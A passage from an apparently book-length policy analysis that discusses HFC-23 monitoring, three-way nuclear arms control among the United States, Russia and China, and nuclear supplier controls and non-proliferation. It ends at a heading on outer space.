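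One possible explanation is unreported HCFC-22 production, which would mean there were more sites than the official count. Another is that known plants released HFC-23 they were supposed to burn. The two are hard to tell apart using air samples, but the second would not be surprising, because burning HFC-23 costs money and produces nothing to sell, and customers cannot tell from the refrigerant whether the factory burned it.

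The earlier arithmetic understates the difficulty of policing 30 plants because it assumes that one visit reveals a year of cheating. A visit to an HCFC-22 plant may show only that the incinerator is running that day. To know whether it runs the rest of the year, regulators need continuous measurements and someone independent to check them. This is affordable at a few dozen plants but would not be at 3,000 workshops, and governments still have to insist on it.

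## Balancing two arsenals, then three: strategic arms control

The illegal CFC makers were hard to police because officials did not know who or where they were, whereas the states with the largest nuclear arsenals are well known. Arms control is hard because each government fears ending up weaker than a rival. Washington and Moscow nevertheless signed several treaties between 1972 and 2010 that limited their nuclear forces, especially their *strategic* ones (roughly, the missiles and bombers that can reach the other's homeland). The last of these treaties expired in February 2026, and American officials say any successor must take account of China.

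### Why two rivals may find it easier

A government with one nuclear rival has only one arsenal to watch. Equal limits are an obvious bargain because neither side has to justify accepting less to its generals or voters. If one side cheats, the other knows whom to punish.

With three powers, it may still be obvious who cheated, because a missile silo is on some country's territory. But retaliation raises the problem Oye described with tit-for-tat in larger groups. If the United States answers a Russian violation by building more long-range missiles, those missiles can also reach China, which may build more in response even though it did nothing wrong.

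In the 1960s the political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a broader case for a *bipolar* world, one with two dominant powers. He argued that each power knows where the main danger comes from, so it is less likely to misjudge who will oppose it. Each also relies mostly on its own strength, so a reckless or disloyal ally can do less damage. Waltz cited the relative peace since 1945 as evidence, but that was a single bipolar system, and both leading powers had nuclear weapons, which may have deterred war by themselves.

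Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of independent powers grows. One of their reasons was that more powers have more ways to interact. Two powers form one pair, three form three pairs and five form ten, so states that quarrel over one issue have more chances to become partners over another.

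Deutsch and Singer's other reason was that a state with more rivals has less attention for each. With N equal powers, each can give any one rival an average of 1/(N − 1) of its attention to the outside world. That is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. They assumed that a state must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before the two drift towards war. If the minimum were 30 percent, for example, five equal powers would on average stay below it. They thought a tight bipolar system was much less stable than one with many powers, though they did not expect the latter to keep the peace forever. They also hoped that governments would slow the spread of nuclear weapons in the meantime.

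In a footnote, Deutsch and Singer set aside radical changes in weapons and very large nuclear stockpiles. That is a serious omission for arms control, because an American planner's attention to Russia leaves less for China, but an American missile adds to the threat both countries face. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* describes the resulting split between traditional theorists, who preferred many powers, and arms-control theorists, who thought nuclear deterrence was more stable between two.

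The evidence does not settle the argument. *International Subsystems* noted that many of the arguments on both sides were a priori. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that three powers are worse than either two or many, and that the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. Its cases are the successor kingdoms of Alexander's empire and China in the third and sixth centuries. Three ancient cases are weak evidence of how nuclear powers will behave, though the alliance pattern does resemble the present alignment of Russia and China. All of this work is also about war, and states can avoid war for decades without agreeing to limit any weapons.

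### The arithmetic of parity

Write A, B and C for the number of weapons that a treaty allows the United States, Russia and China. If only the first two take part and each insists on at least equality, the treaty must satisfy

A ≥ B and B ≥ A.

If two states want parity, any equal pair of numbers satisfies both, so the negotiators only have to choose the level. Adding a third state does not by itself make parity impossible, because three states that each want equality with every other state can also agree at any level, with A = B = C.

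The trouble starts if the United States thinks it may have to fight both rivals at once. It may then insist on matching their combined forces, while each of them insists on matching the United States:

A ≥ B + C, B ≥ A and C ≥ A.

The last two conditions mean that B + C is at least 2A. So A must be at least 2A, which is possible only if A is zero, and then B and C must be zero too. If the three states pursue these demands by building instead of negotiating, their arms race has no end. If each started with 1,550 weapons, the United States would want 3,100. Russia and China would then build up to 3,100 each, and the United States would want 6,200.

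Less ambitious demands can make a deal possible. Suppose the United States still wants to match the other two combined, but Russia and China each settle for a fraction of the American level. The three can then agree on arsenals above zero as long as the two fractions add up to no more than 1.

| Russia's minimum, as a share of the US level | China's minimum | What they need if the US limit is 1,500 | Can all three agree? |
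|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,500 | Yes |
| 70% | 30% | 1,050 + 450 = 1,500 | Yes |
| 70% | 50% | 1,050 + 750 = 1,800 | No |
| 100% | 100% | 1,500 + 1,500 = 3,000 | No |

The top row resembles the Cold War bargain. China had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, but its arsenal was small enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to leave it out of their calculations. A third power may therefore have little effect on a two-party treaty for decades and then disrupt it by expanding its arsenal.

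Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon made a version of this argument in *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, which Brookings published after the last treaty expired. They wrote that the United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match American levels, and that Russia and China would reject limits that kept their combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France.

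Taken literally, these two demands are compatible. Suppose the United States has 1,500 weapons, and Britain and France have 500 between them. If Russia has 1,200 and China 800, neither matches the United States, and together they equal the three Western powers. The demands conflict only if the United States also insists on matching Russia and China combined, because their total would then have to be at most 1,500 to satisfy the United States and at least 2,000 to equal the three Western powers. Whether the United States insists on this depends on how likely it thinks Russia and China are to fight on the same side. Nelson and O'Hanlon describe the two as strategically aligned.

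Their point about change is harder to answer. They cite Pentagon figures that put China's arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2020, about 600 now and possibly 1,000 by 2030. A treaty that fixed today's ratio would require China to stay far behind, while one that allowed for its expected growth would permit a build-up. Nelson and O'Hanlon would therefore replace binding ceilings with information exchanges and political benchmarks that discourage large increases. More states might accept such an agreement, but it would be much shallower in Downs and colleagues' sense.

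### What Washington and Moscow agreed

The main treaties set these limits:

| Agreement | Signed | Main limits | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles: 1,054 on land and up to 710 at sea for the United States, about 1,600 and up to 950 for the Soviet Union | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site; one site each after 1974 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
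| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START | 1991 | 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Expired in February 2026 |

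According to CISAC's *What comes after New START?*, strategic arms control agreements have generally been based on equality. SALT I was an exception, leaving the Soviet Union with more missile launchers. The United States could tolerate this because it led in bombers and in fitting several warheads to one missile. A two-party bargain can therefore offset one side's advantage in one area with the other's advantage in another. But the US Senate disliked the result and asked for equal numbers in future treaties.

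The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because they can drive the other side to build more missiles. If one country can shoot down a hundred incoming missiles, its rival has a reason to add a hundred.

The INF Treaty set the same limit for the United States and the Soviet Union, which was zero missiles of the banned types. The Soviet Union had more of them, so it destroyed 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. Because none were left, neither country had to worry about how its missiles of these types compared with the other's. But the ban covered only these two countries, and China remained free to build the same kinds of missile.

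When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its strategic weapons were spread across four countries: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Washington and Moscow worked together to return the weapons to Russia rather than negotiate a balance among five nuclear powers, and the other three states joined START and gave up their arsenals. This kept the bargain between two parties. It was possible largely because the new states were weak and Moscow still controlled the means of launching the missiles, so the same approach could not be used with China.

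### Twenty-five years without limits

The world had been bipolar for about 25 years before the 1972 agreements, so the number of superpowers cannot explain why limits came when they did.

In *Trilateral Arms Control?* (Kühn, Arbatov and colleagues, 2020), David Santoro attributes the change partly to fear. After the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, both governments saw that they would be safer if they regulated their competition, and they set up a hotline in 1963. Limits on weapons also required them to accept that each could destroy the other and that their forces should stay roughly equal.

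In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons, so an equal limit would have required it to give up that lead, and a freeze would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. The Soviet Union did not come close to catching up in long-range missiles until the end of the decade. China's position today resembles the Soviet one around 1960, which suggests that its reluctance to accept limits may owe as much to being behind as to being third.

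Satellites removed another obstacle to arms control, the difficulty of verification. The Soviet Union was a closed country that resisted foreign inspectors, but by the late 1960s satellites could photograph its missile silos and submarine yards. The 1972 agreements relied on such "national technical means" of verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's.

The method of monitoring also shaped what the treaties controlled. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so SALT I limited launchers. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile, and their strategic arsenals kept growing. On the four outcomes, they reached an agreement and largely obeyed it, but it required little of them and did not reduce the number of warheads they aimed at each other. Deep cuts came only after Moscow accepted on-site inspections in the INF Treaty and START.

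Disputes over other matters could also block a treaty between only two parties. SALT II, signed in 1979, set equal ceilings for both sides. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the treaty never entered into force.

The Cold War was never purely a contest between two powers. Veselov's *Imperfect Bipolarity* shows that the superpowers had to reckon with other powers throughout 1958–1968, and argues that concern about China helped push them to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers could still limit their own forces because the other powers' arsenals were small.

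### A treaty for two in a world of three

Around 2019, according to Santoro, the United States and Russia held 12,685 of the world's 13,890 nuclear warheads, or 91 percent, while China had 290. Assuming the two largest arsenals were the same size, the effective number of nuclear powers was about 2.4, so the world was still close to bipolar by this measure.

The effective number of nuclear powers depends on which warheads are counted. Suppose that by 2030 the United States and Russia each have 5,000 warheads in total and China has 1,000. The effective number is then about 2.4. But many American and Russian warheads are in storage or awaiting dismantlement. If we count only deployed strategic warheads, and China deploys all 1,000 of its warheads against 1,550 each for the other two, the effective number is 2.9. Chinese officials who speak of two superpowers can cite the first count, and American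 officials who speak of three nuclear peers can cite the second.

The first treaty that China affected was the INF Treaty, which it had never signed. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that it banned. But the United States also insisted, Santoro reports, that China was a key driver of the decision. In effect, China was free riding on the treaty. Russia's violation gave the United States a legal reason to leave, and China's missiles made leaving more attractive. It is hard to say whether either alone would have been enough.

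President Trump then asked for a three-way treaty and said China would very much like to join. China denied this and turned him down. In late 2019 the United States invited Russia and China to separate talks. Russia attended a first round in January 2020, but China did not reply.

China argued that the countries with by far the most warheads should cut first. Santoro, writing from an American perspective, called this a solid argument. He still wanted China to join the talks, because its arsenal was growing fast and in secret and it had the money to build many more weapons. He would have left out the other nuclear-armed states for the time being, since more parties would make the talks too big to manage.

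Limiting an agreement to three states may be hard, however. Russia has long wanted any wider agreement to cover Britain and France. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* explains that both are reluctant to join, much as China is, because their arsenals are comparatively small. Nelson and O'Hanlon would include both and make it possible for India, Pakistan and Israel to join. Each addition may settle one state's complaint but create a new one.

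In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years without China. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the United States broke off the two countries' dialogue on strategic stability. A year later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would respect the limits. The two countries had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the suspension removed the prospect of restarting them. American and Chinese officials met to discuss arms control in November 2023, but China later suspended those talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

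New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without any legally binding restrictions on their nuclear forces (Woolf, *Four options for arms control after New START*, 2026). President Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement. Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. The day after the treaty expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a future agreement must also cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range and "exotic" ones that New START left out (summarised in the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography*, 2026).

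### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping held the first summit of the three countries, in Shenzhen, China. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals.

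Daryl Kimball, who wrote the association's commentary on the summit, called the promise useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in a forum that has met since 2010 without producing tangible results on arms control.

Two small signs suggested that China's position might be negotiable. Xi's published remarks did not repeat the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before China will talk. Trump also told Fox News that morning that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, a reduction he called "a hard thing" to do. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, the United States holds more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600. If Trump's account is right, China was asking for a large cut but not for equality, since the United States would still have had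 about five times as many warheads.

Some agreements avoid the parity problem, such as those in which countries notify each other before launching a missile so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The United States and Russia have such an agreement, as do Russia and China, so a three-way version would only need to add the link between Washington and Beijing. The problem it would address is close to the coordination problems that Barrett distinguished from the prisoners' dilemma, because a country that is not planning an attack gains little by hiding a test. China voluntarily warned the United States and others before two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. At the summit, Xi proposed a similar measure, a crisis-communication mechanism.

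A limit would be harder, but ECFR says all three countries could promise to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would be unlikely to exceed it even if it loaded every launcher it has. Russia and China together would be allowed 1,400 and the United States 700, which Nelson and O'Hanlon say Washington cannot accept. In practice China would have fewer than 700, so the United States would have to decide whether it cares more about how many they are allowed or how many they have. ECFR warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

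### China, Russia or the United States

*The Three-Competitor Future* (Rusten and Melamed, 2023) lists China's growing arsenal, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START as challenges to arms control. The effects of these challenges overlap, but the order of events helps to separate them.

Arms control between the United States and Russia was already losing treaties when China had few weapons. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia ratified it in 2000 on condition that the US Senate approve an understanding about the ABM Treaty, which the Senate never did. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty and Russia abandoned START II. The United States said it wanted missile defenses against states such as North Korea and Iran, while Russia suspected it of seeking an advantage over Russia. So outside states can weaken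 an agreement between two great powers without being great powers themselves.

Russia's conduct best explains why no successor to New START was ready. Russia violated the INF Treaty, invaded Ukraine and suspended New START. Those actions would have made a new treaty hard to negotiate and ratify even if China had no nuclear weapons. New START took a year to negotiate in much better conditions, and CISAC calls that fast for a nuclear arms deal.

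The growth of China's arsenal matters more for the decision to let the numerical limits lapse. Russia was willing to keep them for a time, and the United States would have lost no weapons by agreeing. China's absence had not prevented the extension in 2021, when its arsenal was much smaller. The United States refused, but it could have kept the limits for a year or two while watching how fast China built. China had about 600 warheads, and not all of them could reach American territory.

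How fast China will expand its arsenal is uncertain. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, notes that the Pentagon has dropped its earlier projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. It suggests that a three-way deal could become possible if China's expansion slows after the early 2030s, Russia respects the old limits, and the United States stops trying to target every Russian and Chinese missile and bomber. Washington controls only the last condition. Meeting it would relax the demand to match both rivals combined, and without that demand, parity no longer requires all three countries to reduce their arsenals to zero.

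## Holding back new entrants: nuclear suppliers

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the arsenals of two states that already had nuclear weapons. Governments have also tried to stop other states from getting them, mostly by controlling what those states can buy. Few countries have built a bomb without foreign materials, equipment or training, so a small group of suppliers might be able to keep the number of nuclear powers low.

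### A monopoly of one

The first attempt to hold back new entrants began in 1944, before anyone had a bomb, when the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up the world's uranium, especially from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, reported that the trust controlled about 97 percent of world output.

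Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Its forces had captured a stock of uranium in Germany, and Soviet-run mines then produced more in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Central Asia. The 97 percent was a share of what mines produced in 1945, when few people had looked for uranium because few had any use for it. Once governments paid well, prospectors also found plenty in the American West, Canada and Australia. Others could replace the trust's supply within a few years, so ore was less of a chokepoint than it had looked.

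Secrecy worked no better. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from sharing nuclear knowledge even with Britain and Canada, their wartime partners. But spies had already given the Soviet Union much of the information it needed, and Britain developed its own bomb alone and tested it in 1952.

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with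 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect.

The Baruch Plan had at least two key actors even though only the United States had the bomb, because the plan could not work unless the Soviet Union agreed not to build one. The American monopoly probably made a deal harder to reach. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Neither government could offer a matching step, as both could later when they had large arsenals to limit. American leaders who expected their monopoly to last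 also had less reason to compromise.

### Sellers compete for India

After the plan failed, other countries began to sell nuclear technology. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes how Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had the expertise to build reactors by the early 1950s and few qualms about exporting it. The United States and the Soviet Union could not stop these countries, so they decided to compete with them. In December 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, which offered nuclear assistance to countries that promised not to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union soon started a similar programme. Both governments hoped that being the supplier would let them set the conditions of the sale.

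India showed how a buyer could weaken those conditions. Indian officials told British diplomats just enough about India's talks with France to worry them, and in 1955 Britain supplied the design for India's first research reactor on better terms than the French had offered. That July, while the United States was arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's programme, visited Moscow. Indian officials deliberately left the Americans unsure whether he had made a deal. Canada and the United States supplied a larger reactor under a 1956 agreement, and an American company helped design the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. India refused to let international inspectors into its imported facilities and accepted looser arrangements with each seller instead.

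In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from this equipment. It called the explosion peaceful, though Gheorghe cites records showing that Indian leaders saw no real difference between such a device and a weapon. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, did more than the imports to make India want a bomb, and Gheorghe does not claim that the imports had that effect.

### The supplier group

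In 1975, seven nuclear exporters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) met in London to agree on common limits on their sales. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under guidelines adopted in January 1976, members were to avoid selling plants for enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that produce material for a bomb. They could still compete to sell reactors, as long as inspectors could check how buyers used them.

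Enrichment and reprocessing were a much better stage to control than mining. Gheorghe counts 774 research reactors and 671 power reactors worldwide, but only 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Only a few countries exported these plants. A state that could buy a reactor but not a reprocessing plant was still far from having a bomb.

South Korea was an early test. It began looking for a way to build nuclear weapons in 1969, after President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It planned to buy reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American intelligence analysts thought South Korea could have a bomb within ten years. The United States threatened to end its nuclear trade with South Korea and withhold funding for reactors it had already sold. Canada threatened to cancel its reactor sale, and France agreed to withdraw its offer if somebody compensated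 it. South Korea backed down in early 1976. France could ask to be paid for its consent, as Olson expected of schemes that need every seller to take part.

The group tightened its limits in 1991, after the Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that had used foreign help. Members agreed to ban the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to sell nuclear technology only to countries that let inspectors into all their nuclear facilities. But they have since sold a few such plants to countries that already had the technology.

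The group grew from seven members to 48 by 2013, when Serbia joined. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa all joined after years as suppliers outside the group. Each new member leaves one fewer possible source of nuclear exports outside the group, but because the group decides by consensus, each can also block a decision. In 2008 the United States persuaded the other members to exempt India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's formation, from the rule on inspections. India has since sought membership with American and Russian support, but China has opposed it and favours admitting Pakistan. China has also sold reactors to Pakistan, which Gheorghe regards as undermining the group's rules.

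### The Khan network

A supplier group can stop governments from selling a whole plant, but the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan got around this by buying and selling the pieces separately. In the 1970s he took enrichment designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a company involved in a European enrichment project. Pakistan then built its own plant with equipment from many foreign companies. Khan later used similar contacts to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea.

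Khan's network placed orders through traders and front companies in several countries, including some with weak export controls. Many of the goods had ordinary industrial uses, and a firm that made one part might not know what it was for. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, some of them made in a Malaysian factory. Libya abandoned its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. Pakistan's government blamed him personally, but experts doubt that he acted alone because the government had an interest in exporting enrichment equipment.

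Gheorghe counts only states as suppliers, because companies need government approval to export nuclear technology. This works for reactors, which no one can ship unnoticed, but not for parts that officials do not recognise as nuclear. The network turned dozens of workshops and trading companies into suppliers. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded by requiring all states to control exports of such goods. The regime, which seven governments had started, now depended partly on customs officers in every country.

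Still, buying parts did not guarantee a bomb. Libya never came close to building one. North Korea used plutonium from its own reactor in its first test, in 2006, so Gheorghe's claim that Pakistani enrichment technology enabled it to become a nuclear-armed state seems overstated. The network's help probably mattered more for what North Korea could make later.

### Why suppliers cooperated

Gheorghe uses the structure of the market to explain both the sales to India and the refusal to sell to South Korea. When several states sell the same thing, a buyer can ask each to beat the others on price, quality and conditions, so sellers that insist on strict inspections lose orders. Only great powers are strong enough to make suppliers cooperate, and she expects this to work best when there is only one. Two can manage it if their rivalry is mild, but more than two have trouble agreeing on rules and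 on whom to punish.

In a footnote, she illustrates the buyer's advantage with a combination formula. A buyer with ten suppliers who sets four against each other at a time can choose

10! / (4! × 6!) = 210

different groups of four. This exaggerates how much the tenth supplier adds, since the buyer still has only ten sellers to hear from. The second matters far more, because a buyer with a single source has nobody to play it off against. This is why a supplier group can fail even when it includes nearly everyone: one willing seller outside it may be enough.

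Her main evidence comes from archives in several countries and a record of nuclear sales from 1939 to 2014. The number of new nuclear-armed states follows the order she predicts.

| Period | Great powers, in Gheorghe's account | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 |

That is roughly one every four years in the first period, one every eight in the second and one in 24 years in the third. But with only ten cases, different outcomes in one or two countries would change the pattern. The states that most wanted a bomb and could build one may also have gone first. Gheorghe's evidence is stronger when she follows individual deals, because the records show American officials stopping a particular sale and the buyer running out of alternatives.

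Romania, another of her cases, fits less well. It played Western sellers off against each other so successfully that the head of Canada's reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 it also bought plutonium-extraction equipment from France, which was already a member of the supplier group. Romania gave up its ambitions after a revolution overthrew its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in 1989. Supplier pressure made the programme hard to continue, but the new government may not have wanted it anyway.

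Mark Hibbs, a nuclear-trade analyst she quotes, wrote that the superpowers ran the group together without interruption throughout the Cold War. That is a problem for her emphasis on rivalry, because the period included the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s. If they kept cooperating through those years, they may have had a shared interest in doing so that did not depend much on how well they were getting along.

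Coe and Vaynman (2015) offer a reason for such an interest. Their model combines two explanations of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a bargain that most countries accept because they prefer it to a world full of nuclear powers, and as a cartel that the strong impose on the weak. They argue that it has to be both, because some states want a bomb whatever the others do. The superpowers must coerce those states, but coercion is feasible only if most of the rest comply voluntarily. The superpowers also have to act together, because if one restrained its allies while the other armed its own, the first would fall behind.

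On this account, the superpowers came to fear nuclear-armed allies because of France's quarrels with NATO and China's with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman document American and Soviet cooperation in negotiating and enforcing the treaty. They also found support for the model's predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies.

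The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the motive in his review of the article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers turned to non-proliferation because each had become vulnerable to the other's missiles. Either motive would have led to similar treaty negotiations, so records of cooperation alone cannot show which one drove the superpowers. On either account, two states could run the regime because each gained from it directly, which makes them close to a k-group of two.

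### Capability spread further than weapons

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The next table follows Gheorghe in counting India from 1974. The dates for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are approximate because none of them announced its first bomb.

| End of | States with nuclear weapons | What changed during the decade |
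|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 2 | United States and Soviet Union |
| 1959 | 3 | Britain |
| 1969 | 6 | France, China and Israel |
| 1979 | 8 | India and South Africa |
| 1989 | 9 | Pakistan |
| 1999 | 8 | South Africa gave up its weapons |
| 2009 | 9 | North Korea |
| 2019 | 9 | No change |

The ability to make bomb material spread much more widely than nuclear weapons themselves. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that had enrichment or reprocessing facilities at some time between 1939 and 2012. All ten states that ever had nuclear weapons needed such facilities, so the other 21 countries never built a bomb.

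Those 21 were not all close to a weapon. The dataset includes South Korea's later enrichment experiments, in a laboratory that could not make enough material for even one bomb. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes a statement in which Greenpeace attributed to Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within months. That is more countries than had ever had a suitable facility, even counting laboratories.

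The number of states that tried depends on the definition too. Gheorghe's article counts 24 that had sought a bomb, or the ability to make one at short notice, by 2014. The Belfer Center's notice for her seminar talk, *Atomic Marketplace*, gives 31 countries with weapons programmes. (These are not the same 31 as in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset.) On either count, most of the states that tried later stopped.

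The supplier group was only just forming in 1975, when there were seven nuclear-armed states instead of the 15 or 20 that Kennedy had feared. Export controls may explain why the number hardly grew afterwards, but they cannot explain why it was already so far below his forecast.

### Why capable states stopped

A government that acts only on its interests will build a bomb if

value of having it > cost of acquiring it + penalties for doing so.

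Suppose supplier controls raise the cost of building a bomb from 20 to 60, and there are no penalties for building one. A state that values a bomb at 10 won't build one with or without the controls, and a state that values it at 100 will build one either way. The controls change the decision only for states that value a bomb at between 20 and 60. So supplier controls can be very effective at raising the cost and still have little to do with why most countries without a bomb don't have one.

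Pakistan was near the top of any scale of how much governments wanted a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later its prime minister, said in 1965 that his people would eat grass if necessary to match an Indian bomb. Brazil was probably near the bottom. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, its navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." The navy was developing uranium enrichment at the time. An official's assurance is weak evidence of what a government secretly wants, but Brazil did master enrichment and has never built a bomb. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* lists Brazil among the latecomers that united suppliers held back. The suppliers certainly slowed its programme, but they did not stop it from gaining the capability.

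The effect of supplier control is hard to separate from that of technical difficulty. Carlson (2022) describes the difficulty of developing enrichment and reprocessing as a major obstacle to proliferation, but developing them is difficult partly because states cannot simply buy the plants. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that a civil nuclear energy programme improves a country's technical skills but also gives it more to lose from sanctions. South Korea had trained scientists, but it also had reactors on order, and the United States could threaten to block their supply.

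Security guarantees reduce the value of having a bomb. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build one and were founding members of the supplier group, so export controls cannot explain their restraint. American protection is a more likely reason. South Korea's programme began when that protection looked less reliable, which is better evidence than the fact that protected states have stayed non-nuclear. The historian Hal Brands, another contributor to the Maddux and Macdonald forum, asks how much of the effect came from the promise of protection and how much from the American troops stationed in those countries. Britain and France built their own bombs despite being allied with the United States, so neither the promise nor the troops were always enough.

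The Non-Proliferation Treaty's influence is the hardest to measure because, as Raustiala pointed out, many members were not building nuclear weapons anyway. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency help mainly by detecting violations, since neither has the power to enforce the rules. Even detection has relied on outsiders. Wasil and colleagues report that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, after which the agency's inspectors confirmed the violation. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran began complying less as American sanctions grew.

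Great powers also make exceptions when they have other priorities. The United States objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, said that the government still objected but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Suppliers can also have strategic reasons to sell. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) attributes sensitive nuclear transfers more to the supplier's strategic position than to its commercial interests. Rules against competing for orders will not deter a supplier that wants its customer to be able to threaten a common enemy.

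Weak demand and American protection probably account for most of the capable states that never built a bomb. Supplier control seems to have mattered most for a smaller group that wanted one, lacked the technology and depended on countries that could refuse to sell it. That group was still important because, by Gheorghe's count, twelve states had weapons or near-weapons ambitions between 1975 and 1980, and if even half had succeeded, the number of nuclear powers would have nearly doubled.

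Several of these restraints may now be weakening at the same time. Bell (2023) argues that the United States will have to "pay more" for non-proliferation deals as the sources of its influence decline, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation that the regime depends on. Gheorghe predicted a sharp rise in proliferation as the world moved towards having several great powers after 2014. No new state has acquired the bomb since then, but weapons programmes take so long that this is only mild evidence against her prediction.

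By 2014 she counted only one state still trying to put itself within reach of a bomb, Saudi Arabia. It bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and has since invited rival bids for power plants, much as India did in the 1950s. It has also refused to give up the right to enrich uranium. In 2018 its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. Suppliers could make a Saudi bomb slower and more expensive to build by agreeing on strict terms, but by his account the decision to build one depends on whether Iran does.

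## Sharing a commons with more users: outer space

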